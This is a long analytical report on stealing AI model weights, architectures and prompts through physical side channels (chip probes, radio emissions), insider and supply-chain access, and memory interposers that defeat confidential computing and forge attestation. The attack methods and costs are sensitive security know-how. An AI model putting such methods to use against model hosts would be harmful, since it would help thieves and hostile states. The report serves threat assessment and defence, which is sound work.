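BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores, but large language models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, specialised units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. They used infrared images to find the processing blocks on the bare chip, then placed a small probe over them.

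The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. It again set three of every four inputs to zero, so that it had to test only 256 values for each weight.

Kraken improved on BarraCUDA by predicting more of the signal. On these Tensor Cores, one weight multiplies 16 inputs at once. BarraCUDA had predicted the signal from a single thread and treated the others as noise. Kraken summed the predicted bit flips for all 16 results, which described the real signal much better.

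The network reuses the same weight later in each recording, as it slides its filters across the image. When the team combined measurements from three of these uses, the correct value for one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

Typical results were less impressive. Kraken gives two averages for the traces needed per weight without combining moments, 300,000 and 100,000, and does not explain the difference. It contrasts these with the "millions" needed in BarraCUDA, but BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same kind of board was also 300,000, so the typical saving was threefold at most. Kraken did achieve this on more parallel hardware, with the chip running almost 50% faster.

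The experiment shows that Tensor Cores leak weights to someone with a probe on the chip and control over the inputs. The team did not recover the network's second layer.

### Kraken from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues then tried to read weights without touching the hardware. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with public weights, on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. An antenna picked up radio waves at 2,565 MHz, the frequency of the card's core clock. The memory clock's signal was much stronger, but the team expected the core clock's signal to carry more information about the numbers in the calculation.

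The team first checked whether the signal depended on the weights. In one test, with the antenna 25 cm away, they compared recordings in which a weight stayed the same with recordings in which it changed at random. After 300,000 recordings, they found a clear statistical difference. This shows that something about the weight leaks, but not that an attacker could work out its value.

When the team tried to recover weights, it moved the antenna back to one metre and put glass between the antenna and the card. The card adds eight products at a time, so each total depends on eight weights. The team assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them and had 5,106 possible values to test for the eighth. It used 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 recordings of each, or 2 million in total.

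It did this for one weight in each of three matrices (tables of weights) in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. A random ranking would put it around 2,550th on average, so the signal contained useful information. But an attacker could not have been certain of any of the three, because the ranking doesn't show which candidate is correct. The team also presents these weights as examples, so others may be harder to recover.

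A million recordings from 25 cm, with nothing in the way, gave noticeably better results than 2 million from a metre away through glass. Even the better results fit the team's verdict that the leak is not yet practical to exploit.

### From one weight to a trillion

The cost of recovering a model's weights has two parts, making the recordings and testing the guesses, and they grow differently.

One recording captures the use of many weights, so an attacker can analyse the same set of recordings again for each weight. A larger model takes longer to run, which makes each recording longer, but in principle the attacker does not need more recordings. Some large models use only part of their weights for each word, and these would require more. The attacker also has to make a new set of guesses for every weight, so Horváth and colleagues describe the effort as growing in proportion to the number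 of weights.

Kraken's figures allow a rough calculation of what this would mean for a large model, although the team did not publish one itself. The total number of comparisons is:

comparisons = weights × guesses per weight × traces

For a trillion weights, with 5,106 guesses for each and 4,000 averaged traces, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁹. But 5,106 guesses are enough only if the attacker knows the other seven weights in each sum. For an attacker who does not, Horvath and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight, or about 18 trillion. The total is then about 7 × 10²⁸, which is about 140 times 5 × 10²⁶, one of the highest published estimates of the number of operations used to train a model.

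BarraCUDA's six minutes of computing per weight give some idea of how long this would take. If the computer tested about 35,000 values against all 20 million traces in that time, it made roughly 2 billion comparisons a second. At that speed, 10,000 such computers would need:

| Weights in the model | Other seven weights known | Other seven weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18 minutes | 115,000 years |
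| 1 trillion | 12 days | 115 million years |

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Better software and newer chips would shorten them, while checking several moments in each recording would lengthen them. The figure of 5,106 is also a little uncertain. Horvath and colleagues say it covers every value between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 in size, but the model's number format has about 8,500 values in that range, and 5,106 fits a range that starts near 10⁻⁶. The two columns differ by a factor of more than 3 billion, so none of these corrections would close the gap.

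### Separating a weight from its neighbours

The gap arises because the chip stores only the sum of eight products, so the attacker cannot predict the stored number from one weight alone. Guessing all eight 16-bit weights together would take 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is too many to try.

Horvath and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the attacker varies the input to one weight and keeps the other seven inputs fixed. The sum of the other seven products then stays the same, so the attacker has to guess that sum and the one weight. The sum has at most 2³² possible values and the weight has about 2¹², which gives a limit of about 2⁴⁴ combinations.

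The shortcut doesn't work well on a language model, because the attacker can't control the inputs precisely enough. The model replaces each word or piece of a word that a user types with a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. Changing a word changes the whole list, so the attacker can't vary one number and leave the other seven alone, or set seven of them to zero as in the attacks on image networks.

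The team mentions using a laser to hold values inside the chip constant, but doubts that this would be practical. The alternative is to pick up each multiplication separately inside the Tensor Core, before the chip adds the results. If that worked, the attacker would need only a few thousand guesses per weight, close to the figures in the left-hand column of the table. But the team could not determine exactly how Tensor Cores compute intermediate sums, and left attacks on Tensor Cores to future work.

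The left-hand column therefore assumes that someone has solved the hardest part of the problem, and the right-hand column assumes more control over the inputs than an ordinary user of a language model has. Neither estimate applies to an attacker who lacks both advantages, however many computers they own.

### Obstacles besides computing

Rakin's doubts about scale look justified, but attackers may run short of good measurements rather than computing power. Suppose a model with a trillion weights takes 20 milliseconds to produce a word. Kraken's radio receiver took 4 million samples a second, so it would record 80,000 samples per word, or one for every 12.5 million weights.

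Two million such recordings would contain 160 billion samples. Each sample would have to reveal about six weights, each with 5,106 possible values, which is more than 70 bits. A noisy radio measurement contains far less. The attacker would need many more recordings, a much faster receiver, or several receivers, so the number of recordings can stay the same only up to some model size.

Kraken's close-range experiment used an oscilloscope that was 5,000 times faster, at 20 billion samples a second. That speed would remove this limit, but the probe has to be next to the chip and picks up signals from only part of it. A model with a trillion weights would also run on many chips, each needing its own probes.

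Attackers also need to know the exact inputs. They know the prompts they send to a language model, but a busy service processes these together with other customers' prompts, which they don't know. Averaging repeated measurements also takes time. Sending 4,000 prompts 500 times each, at one a second, would take 23 days, and the company might notice the repetition.

Small errors also build up across layers. An attacker who gets a weight slightly wrong in one layer will miscalculate the inputs to the next and make worse guesses there. This helps explain why Qaiss and colleagues' simulated attacker did much worse on the second layer than on the first.

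A stolen copy of a network can still work with some errors in its weights, but how much error is tolerable varies widely between networks. Horváth and colleagues added random errors to the weights of several image classifiers and measured how well they still worked. MobileNet, a compact network for phones and similar devices, needed a correlation of at least 0.9994 between the altered and original weights to stay above 77.8% accuracy. They put the highest correlation that attacks had achieved at 0.9975. DenseNet-121, a larger network, was still 80% accurate at a correlation of about 0.997. Within the same family of networks, deeper ones were more sensitive to errors.

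These simulations did not include language models, whose tolerance for errors may be different. Companies often round their models' weights to 8 or even 4 bits without ruining them. This is only weak evidence that many small errors are harmless, because rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer in the same way as an attacker's mistakes.

### Fine-tuned open models

An attacker may not need to recover a whole model. Many companies fine-tune a model whose weights are public, training it further for a particular job. If they change only a few weights, the attacker can download the rest. Horvath and colleagues use this argument to explain why a slow attack could still matter.

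Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique, leaves each large matrix of weights unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two much narrower matrices. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If the narrow matrices are 8 numbers wide, they contain only 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

A company that corrected four such matrices in each of 32 layers would add about 8.4 million secret weights. Under the favourable assumptions above, one computer could test the guesses for all of them in about a day. With 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight, the attack would require about 6 × 10²³ comparisons, roughly a thousandth of the training estimate used earlier. Horvath and colleagues consider that manageable for an attacker with enough computing power. At BarraCUDA's speed, it would still take 10,000 computers nearly 1,000 years, so the attacker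 would need much more efficient software.

LoRA greatly reduces guessing, but it doesn't make the signal clearer or give the attacker control over the inputs. The Kraken team did not recover any LoRA weights, and its test from a metre away used Llama's original weights. The assumption that the attacker knows seven of the eight weights in a sum is also doubtful for LoRA, because all eight may be secret if the chip processes the narrow matrices separately.

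Companies can instead add the correction to the original matrix before running the model. The attacker would then know roughly what every weight is, because fine-tuning usually changes each one only slightly. That could make the guesses much easier to narrow down, but the differences between them would also be harder to measure. Nobody seems to have tested which effect matters more.

The argument is strongest for a company that runs a lightly modified open model on hardware that an attacker can reach. It doesn't apply to the leading companies' own models, because their original weights are secret too. A fine-tuned model also usually costs far less to make than the model it started from, so attackers have less reason to mount an elaborate operation to steal the changes. The exception is a model fine-tuned on data that is valuable in itself, such as medical records, if the weights reveal something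 about the data.

### Reading prompts and answers

Users' prompts and the model's answers are much smaller targets than its weights. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits of information. But a user normally sends a prompt only once, whereas an attacker can record the same weights millions of times. An attacker who wants prompts or answers therefore has to do most of the work beforehand, on another device.

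*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* reports an experiment of this kind on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The computer ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B on its main processor, and the team placed a probe under its circuit board. They targeted the last step in producing each token, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of 2,048 numbers by a large matrix.

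The simplest attack tried to identify which of 50 words, most of them related to health or privacy, the model was producing. After training on about 1,700 recordings of each word, it was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With 250 recordings per word, it was right 89% of the time.

In a more ambitious version, the team estimated the 2,048 numbers from the recording. Because Llama's weights are public, the team could then calculate the scores itself and choose from the whole vocabulary. This worked 94.3% of the time for words in the training recordings. For 25 other words, the right token was almost never among the top five choices, but it was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. That could reveal the subject of a conversation, such as an illness, but not its exact wording.

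The same 2,048 numbers also contain information about the prompt. The team trained a second model to turn them back into text, using 2.7 million prompts run through Llama in software. In 1,024 tests on real recordings, the second model recovered the prompt's keyword 88.7% of the time. But every test prompt told Llama to say "hello" followed by one word, so the keyword was almost all there was to recover. The result is weak evidence that an attacker could read a long private conversation.

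The researchers also made the measurements easier than they would be in practice. They fixed the processor's speed, and an electrical signal from the board marked the start of the step they wanted to record. They argue that an attacker could manage without either aid, but they did not test this, and they did not try the attack on a GPU.

A data centre would add further difficulties. Its GPUs usually process many users' requests together, so a recording would mix their words. The attacks that cover the whole vocabulary also need the model's final matrix, which a company with a secret model does not publish. Query attacks like the one by Carlini and colleagues can recover that matrix up to symmetries, so keeping it secret may be only a partial defence.

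The length of an answer is easier to learn. In Kraken's radio recordings of the RTX 4090, each generated token appeared as a separate burst of activity, and Horvath and colleagues could count the bursts by eye. This worked even when the card was producing 32 copies of the same answer at once. Answers to 32 different users would start and finish at different times, so the attacker would have to work out which bursts belonged to which user.

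## Who can get close to data-centre hardware

Recording a network's architecture takes seconds, while published attempts to recover even a few thousand weights have taken up to ten days. The danger from any one person therefore depends on how long they can stay near the hardware, as well as how near they can get. "Physical access" covers people who differ greatly in both, as these rough estimates show:

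| Who | How near | For how long | What stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Outside the fence, often 50 metres or more | Minutes, or days in a parked van | Distance and patrols |
| Neighbour in a shared building | A few metres | Months or years | Room layout and shielding |
| Cleaner or maintenance contractor | Beside the rack | Minutes at a time, on many visits | Escorts, locked racks, bans on devices |
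| Technician | Inside the server | Hours at a time, for years | Searches, logs, working in pairs |
| Supplier or shipper | Inside a component | Briefly, but an implant stays | Seals, and inspection on delivery |
| Operator | Anywhere | Permanently | Contracts, audits, fear of losing customers |
| Host government | Anywhere the operator can go, and the land outside | Permanently | The diplomatic cost of discovery |

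### Strangers and neighbours

A passer-by has enough time to capture a model's architecture but is probably too far away. At 100 metres, even with no competing signals, ModelSpy would need an antenna about four metres across. A large rural site can keep strangers that far away, but a data centre in a city may have a public pavement along one wall.

Governments plan for a similar range of distances. According to EE World's *What are the three levels of TEMPEST testing?*, the strictest level assumes an attacker one metre away or in the next room, and the other two assume 20 and 100 metres. The levels limit how strongly certified equipment may radiate, so they don't show that anyone could read data from an accelerator 100 metres away.

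Another customer in the same building may be a bigger problem. Many companies keep their servers in colocation centres, where several customers rent space for their own machines. A rival could rent the next cage, hide an antenna in an ordinary-looking server and leave it running for years. The building would supply power and a network connection, so the rival could collect the recordings remotely.

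A neighbour in the same building would have to separate the overlapping signals of many accelerators. The neighbour could more realistically target a model's architecture than its weights, since Kraken's recordings from a metre away left the attacker unsure of every weight. A developer that occupies the whole building avoids this risk.

### Contractors and technicians

Popular Science describes a hypothetical attacker who carries ModelSpy's equipment down a hallway in a backpack and leaves with the architecture of the model running on that floor. Data-centre guards would probably search the backpack. But a cleaner standing beside the rack could use a smaller antenna, and a few minutes would be enough to recover the architecture if the attacker had practised on the same hardware. To collect enough recordings to recover the weights, the cleaner would have to leave a device behind, and it would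 have to go unnoticed for weeks.

Technicians open servers as part of their job, so they could attach a sensor to a power cable while replacing a part. A probe on the chip is much harder to hide. BarraCUDA had to remove the heatsinks from its boards, and a data-centre accelerator without its cooler would soon slow down or shut off, which monitoring software would report. The technician would need a cooler with a built-in probe, which someone else would have to design and make.

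An attacker also has to store the recordings. ModelSpy analyses 10,000 samples a second, which at two bytes each is 1.7 gigabytes a day and fits on a memory card. Kraken's oscilloscope took 20 billion samples a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 50 seconds at one byte each. A hidden device could reduce the storage needed by saving only the useful moments, but it would still need its own fast electronics, power and cooling. A small implant is therefore much better suited to stealing an architecture than to stealing weights.

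### Suppliers

IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed. The attack by Maia and colleagues needed a sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable, and the cable's manufacturer could build that sensor into the cable. But a manufacturer may not know which customer will receive a particular part. Someone who intercepts a delivery knows where it is going but has less time to alter the equipment.

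Buyers often can't trace where their parts come from. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on federal agencies' searches for banned Chinese telecoms equipment. Officials told the GAO that some manufacturers would not share details of their suppliers, according to the trade publication MeriTalk in *GAO* (2026). Most of the agencies found little or no banned equipment, but they were looking for known brands. A sensor hidden in a reputable company's power supply would be much harder to find.

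### The operator

When a developer rents machines, the data-centre operator already has all the access it needs. It can fit probes openly and practise on identical accelerators from the same delivery. It can also move other customers' work elsewhere so that nearby machines don't mask the signal. If the developer sells access to its model, the operator can become a customer and send prompts while it records. The operator therefore avoids most of the obstacles that distance and the need for secrecy create for other attackers.

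The operator still faces the obstacles that come from the chip and the model, and no published method would let even an operator recover a large model's weights through side channels. An operator that can read the server's memory or disks has no reason to try, so side channels matter most when confidential computing or encryption prevents this.

Large cloud companies also have a strong reason not to steal models, because one proven theft could drive away their customers. That is less reassuring if the operator builds rival models or is owned by a state. A few employees could act without the company's knowledge. A developer can reduce the risk by leasing an empty building and bringing its own machines, guards and locks, though the building's owner may still control the power supply and the rooms next door.

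### The host government

A government can order a data-centre operator to cooperate and may be able to forbid it from telling its customers. It also controls customs and can place people in neighbouring buildings or at the power company. A developer that builds its own data centre abroad avoids relying on a foreign operator, but the foreign government can still get close to the hardware.

IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many AI data centres into non-Western countries, where it considers them especially vulnerable. The developer then has to judge both the host country and the companies working there, which can be difficult.

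Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is a current example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) summarises a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. The company also faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to listed companies. None of these allegations concerns side channels or model theft. But if the claim about the executive is correct, a developer renting from such a company could have exposed the hardware it used to a government it had never dealt with.

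Chinese developers have also faced this risk. Lau and colleagues report that they had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, through a loophole that the Commerce Department moved to close in November. This meant placing their models on machines that another company controlled in another country.

### How far states have gone to get close

Declassified records show that states have spent years trying to get sensors near each other's machines. *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency wrote in 1972 and declassified in 2007, begins with an officer inspecting the area around a small American code room in Japan in 1962. About 100 feet (30 metres) away, he found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital that the Japanese government controlled. The antenna had disappeared by the next day, and the history doesn't identify who put it there.

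Two years later, Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy. They also found a large metal grid buried in the concrete above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. The NSA suspected that these devices might pick up the workings of cipher machines as well as conversations.

The Americans already knew that such spying could work. During the Second World War, Bell Labs engineers set up equipment across a New York street from an army code room, about 80 feet away. They recorded its signals for an hour and recovered about 75% of the secret text within another four hours. The army responded by telling commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter, which extended only 50 feet in each direction, less than the distance at which Bell Labs had read the messages. A later rule extended the zone to 200 feet in every direction, but the NSA admits that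 this figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could manage. The distance from a data centre to its fence may likewise depend more on the size of the plot than on how far away an antenna can pick up signals.

Stations that could not control the surrounding 200 feet could instead run at least ten teletypewriters at once, so that their signals would mask each other. Accelerators in a full data hall mask each other's signals in the same way during normal operation.

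#### The bugged typewriters

The best-documented case is Project GUNMAN, an NSA operation that *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes in detail. In 1983 an allied government warned the Americans that it had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy's equipment. The NSA replaced almost all the plug-in equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped about 11 tons of old equipment and sensitive waste home for examination. The search eventually found 16 bugged IBM typewriters in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, the first of which had arrived in 1976.

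Each typewriter moved a different combination of metal arms for each character. The Soviets had replaced six of these arms with ones with a strong magnet in the tip. A sensor inside a metal bar detected the magnets' movements and turned each keystroke into a four-bit code. After eight characters, it sent the codes by radio to a listening post. The Soviets had added both the sensor and a clear signal for it to detect. A supplier of AI hardware might do the same by making a part radiate more strongly when the chip is busy.

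Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while the typewriters were with Soviet customs. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour.

American inspectors missed the bugs for about eight years. When they examined typewriters in 1978, the technician X-rayed only the electrical parts, but the bugs of that time ran on batteries. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off during an inspection, and they hid the transmissions among television signals. The technician who finally found a bug, after the NSA had taken thousands of X-rays, attributed the discovery to luck.

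*Cold War Bugging of Soviet Facilities* (Schneier, 2022) describes how American agencies also planted bugs in the walls, ceilings and cars of Soviet officials. The Soviets clearly understood the danger, and banned their own staff from using electric typewriters for classified work.

#### From typewriters to models

These operations are good evidence that a state will go to great trouble to get close to a valuable secret, but much weaker evidence that it could steal a model. A bug that sends four bits per keystroke transmits about 20 bits a second at five keystrokes a second, which is fast enough to steal a password but far too slow to steal a large model's weights.

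States also have alternatives they lacked in 1976. Congressional Research Service analysts Jaikaran and Benson (2026) argue in *Background on TEMPEST*, a memo for Senator Ron Wyden, that ordinary hacking now works so well that spies rarely need to collect emissions. They also note that data centres are usually set apart and fortified, and that their many machines mask each other's signals. They say less is known about the skill an attack requires or how well laboratory results carry over to real targets.

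Jaikaran and Benson think passive collection may suit a foreign intelligence service in some situations, because it avoids the risk of planting malware or a nearby sensor. That advantage depends on the signal's range. They mention antennas working up to a mile away in good conditions, but the published attacks on GPUs worked within a few metres. A spy targeting an accelerator would probably have to place a sensor nearby and take that risk.

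### Guarding a data centre against its owner

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is a proposal from MIRI, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It treats the data centre's owner as the adversary. In its scenario, a treaty limits what countries may do with AI chips. Inspectors would monitor the fibre-optic cables that carry data into and out of the data centre, and the owner might try to smuggle data past them, for example with hidden radio transmitters or by sending ultrasound through the cooling water. In model theft, by contrast, the chips give off the signal by accident, and the owner may be the one trying to pick it up.

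The proposal assumes guards, cameras and unannounced inspections, and an owner who will cheat only if there is little risk of getting caught. Most importantly, it allows a leak of a few thousand bits a second, because stopping every leak would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about three and a half years to smuggle out.

To keep leaks below that level, MIRI relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data that a noisy channel can carry:

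C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the signal occupies, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. A signal that occupies a billion hertz can carry only about 1,000 bits a second if it is 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Inspectors can weaken the signal with barriers and raise the noise with jammers.

In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks, with a jammer inside. The inspectors' receiver stores the jamming pattern and can subtract it, so they can still detect a hidden transmitter. Cooling water falls through open air to interrupt any sound or electric current travelling along it. A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

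Excluding guards and inspections, the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Destroying ten racks to search for hidden devices would cost about $40 million at MIRI's price of $4 million a rack, as much as the parts for more than 250 groups. The parts estimate assumes mass production, and MIRI found the price of power filters particularly hard to estimate. The costs are only a rough guide because the proposal comes from three weeks of research without a prototype.

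#### Protecting a tenant's model

A developer could use some of these defences to protect a model in a rented building. Barriers and noise that can hide a deliberate transmitter should hide a chip's accidental emissions even better. But the plan as a whole suits a treaty much better than it suits a tenant, for several reasons:

- **Small secrets.** The leak that the treaty tolerates would still let out an encryption key almost at once.
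- **Late discovery.** A country caught breaking a treaty has failed, but a thief caught after copying the weights still has them.
- **Sampling.** If one rack in ten hides a device, taking apart ten racks at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the device is in one rack out of 1,000, the chance is 1%. A treaty violator would probably need many devices, while a thief may need only one. These figures also assume that inspectors never miss a device, and the 1978 search in Moscow shows that they can.
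- **Power cables.** Commercial filters usually let through frequencies of a few kilohertz, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that a GPU's current varies mostly below 20 kHz. MIRI would add noise to the cables to cover this gap.
- **Control of the doors.** An enclosure is useless against someone who can open it. The developer would need its own guards and inspectors inside, and a host government could refuse to admit them or expel them later.

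The enclosure would therefore help most against neighbours and visiting contractors. If the developer distrusts the host government, keeping its most valuable models out of that country is probably safer than relying on any equipment it could install there.

### Action in Congress

On 4 March 2026, Senator Wyden and Representative Brown asked GAO to investigate the threat that Jaikaran and Benson had described (Wyden and Brown, 2026). They warn that adversaries could use emissions to steal important technology from American companies. They also ask what it would cost to build protection into phones and computers, but do not mention AI data centres. GAO last reviewed the subject in *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), which covered only the Defense Department, and does not appear to have published a new review.

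Other measures deal with AI security more directly, mostly through the Defense Department's buying power:

- Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act orders physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems that the department buys, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).
- An amendment that Houchin (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have the department build and test prototype data centres that can resist attacks by states. It covers insiders and supply chains, and calls for cost estimates for new and existing buildings. It does not name side channels. Congress was still negotiating the 2027 defence bill, to which the amendment belongs, at the start of December.
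- A Senate bill introduced on 29 September would make the department's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of weights. They would have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

Better vetting and supply-chain checks would make it harder to plant a sensor, though neither proposal mentions emissions. They would do little about a neighbour or a host government, who can get close to the supplier's machines without working for the supplier. The prototype data centres could be more informative if the department used them to measure how far the signals from working racks travel.

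## What else an attacker with access could do

Someone who can fit a sensor inside a server can usually do something more direct, such as reading the data on its way to the GPU, so sceptics argue that nobody would bother with a side channel. But access to the building is separate from access to the files. A technician may be able to open a server without having a password for the weights, an engineer with the password may never see the building, and a neighbour behind the wall has neither kind of access.

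The main routes compare roughly as follows:

| Route | Access the thief needs | What the thief gets | Chance of being noticed | Success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files with a stolen password | A login that opens the weights | The exact model | High if the owner watches large transfers | A routine way to steal other kinds of data |
| Recruiting an insider | An employee who already has permission | The exact model, or techniques the employee remembers | Moderate, since copying can look like work | Long used by intelligence agencies |
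| Reading the connection to the GPU | The inside of the server, before the model loads | The exact weights | Moderate, since staff could find the device | Whole networks, in experiments |
| Memory interposer | One short visit, plus control of the server's software | Keys, or a protected program's data | Fairly low after the visit | Keys from recent server processors, in experiments |
| Training on the model's answers | A customer account | An imitation | High, because the owner sees every question | Alleged on a large scale |
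| Side channel | Anything from a few metres away to touching the chip | An architecture, or some weights of a small network | Low from outside the building | Experiments only |

An engineer would copy the files and a technician would probably tamper with the server, so the sceptics are right that both have better options than a side channel. Their argument is weaker for a neighbour, who can do neither and must either use an antenna or query the model through its public interface. Queries reveal only part of the model's architecture, so the antenna may be the better choice for a neighbour who wants the rest.

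### Copying the files

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A thief with a working password could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. The owner might notice that much data leaving, so the thief could slow the copy to 10 megabits a second and finish in 18.5 days. The slow copy would yield about 100 million times as many weights as BarraCUDA's ten days of recording, in less than twice the time and with no errors.

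A recruited employee can do the same without stealing a password. The attacker's main risk is in first approaching the employee, who may report it. An owner that logs who opens the weights will also know whom to question afterwards.

Encryption limits what people without a login can take. A technician can pull a storage drive out of a server, but can't read an encrypted drive without the key.

### Reading the connection to the GPU

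Before a server can run a model, it must copy the weights from its main memory to its GPUs, usually over a connection called PCIe. In the Hermes attack of 2021, researchers recorded this traffic and rebuilt whole neural networks from it. According to *CloakLM*, the rebuilt networks were lossless copies, and the attackers needed only the recorded traffic.

Hermes could recover whole networks because the connection carries the weights. The attacker still has to work out which numbers belong to which layer, but this is fairly easy because common software stores the weights in long unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order.

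The attacker's device does have to be attached when the server sends the weights to the GPU. This normally happens once, when the service starts, and the weights then stay in the GPU's memory. A device attached later will miss them until the next restart, but a technician who switches the server off to fit it would cause that restart anyway.

Stealing a large model would also take several devices. An Nvidia H200 GPU holds 141 gigabytes, so two terabytes of weights would fill at least 15 GPUs, each with its own connection. The thief would have to fit devices throughout two eight-GPU servers, or collect the model in pieces over several restarts. That is a lot of tampering, but much less work than recovering a trillion weights from radio signals.

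*CloakLM* also describes TunnelS, a software method for an attacker who controls the drivers on another machine in the same data centre. The attacker copies the GPU's memory while the connection is idle, without interrupting the model.

Confidential computing on Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips blocks the Hermes attack by encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. It leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. The hardware only controls which programs may read them. An attacker who could probe that memory directly could read the weights, but the memory sits inside the same package as the GPU's processor, so reaching it would be far harder than attaching a device to a connector.

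### Memory interposers

The main processor's memory is easier to reach because it sits in removable modules. An interposer fits between a module and its slot and can observe or alter the traffic. Since 2025, researchers have published at least four such attacks on confidential computing.

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Cost of parts | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, by taking its signing keys |
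| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, by redirecting memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, by taking keys |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Mainly Intel TDX, by discarding changes to memory |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are chip makers' versions of confidential computing. All three rely on attestation, in which the processor signs a report to prove to a remote customer that the protection is on. An attacker who can forge these reports can trick the customer into sending secrets to an unprotected machine.

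#### Recognising encrypted data

WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. They exploit these processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An attacker can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their originals, which works only for data with few possible values.

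A signing key has far too many possible values for a dictionary, but the processor handles secret numbers in small pieces. Suppose it processes a secret 256-bit number four bits at a time, fetching one of 16 table entries for each piece. The attacker first records what each entry looks like when encrypted, then watches which one the processor fetches. Each fetch reveals four bits, so 64 fetches reveal the whole number. For the kind of signature these processors use, anyone who knows that number can calculate the signing key.

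In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an Intel attestation key this way from a single signature. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

The attack also needed control of the server's operating system. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the team worked out how the processor spreads data across them and moved the important data to the monitored one. The equipment was bulky, and the team had to slow down the server's memory to use it. TEE.fail was therefore harder than it sounds in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), which includes a description of it as a three-minute attack. It was within reach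 of a dishonest operator but not a visiting cleaner.

Researchers call this kind of attack a ciphertext side channel, so interposer attacks and side-channel attacks overlap. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2024 attack HyperTheft extracted model weights through such a channel. If so, the sceptics' easier route is sometimes a side channel too, though it requires much more access than an attack using an antenna.

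#### Altering memory

Battering RAM and DDRop change what the processor reads. In Battering RAM, the interposer passes everything along normally at first. According to The Hacker News (2025), it then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older copy. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says limited physical access to the motherboard is enough.

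DDR5 memory made that trick impractical, so De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues developed another in *DDRop* (2026). Their interposer causes an error as the processor writes to memory, then hides the warning. The memory discards the new data, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

On Intel's TDX, the attacker can use this to switch a customer's protected machine into debug mode, which lets the operator read its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working. The attacker can then restore the original settings, and the customer's program keeps running normally. In a second version, the attacker starts a machine with a back door and gives it the identity of a trustworthy one.

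DDRop runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install, so a technician could do it in one visit. The $159 cost excludes labour and research, but the team has published the designs. The attacker still needs control of the server's software, which an operator has but most technicians don't.

#### Whether GPU protections held

Chuang and colleagues also tested Nvidia's confidential computing. They presented a valid Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another, and ran an unprotected language-model service on the second computer. The service passed every check. The researchers did not extract data from a protected GPU.

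A developer that rents machines might send out its weights only after checking the attestation. A dishonest operator could use this method to pass that check and receive the weights on an ordinary server, without needing to break the GPU's encryption. It doesn't work against a model that already runs on properly protected hardware, unless the operator can make the developer load the model again somewhere else.

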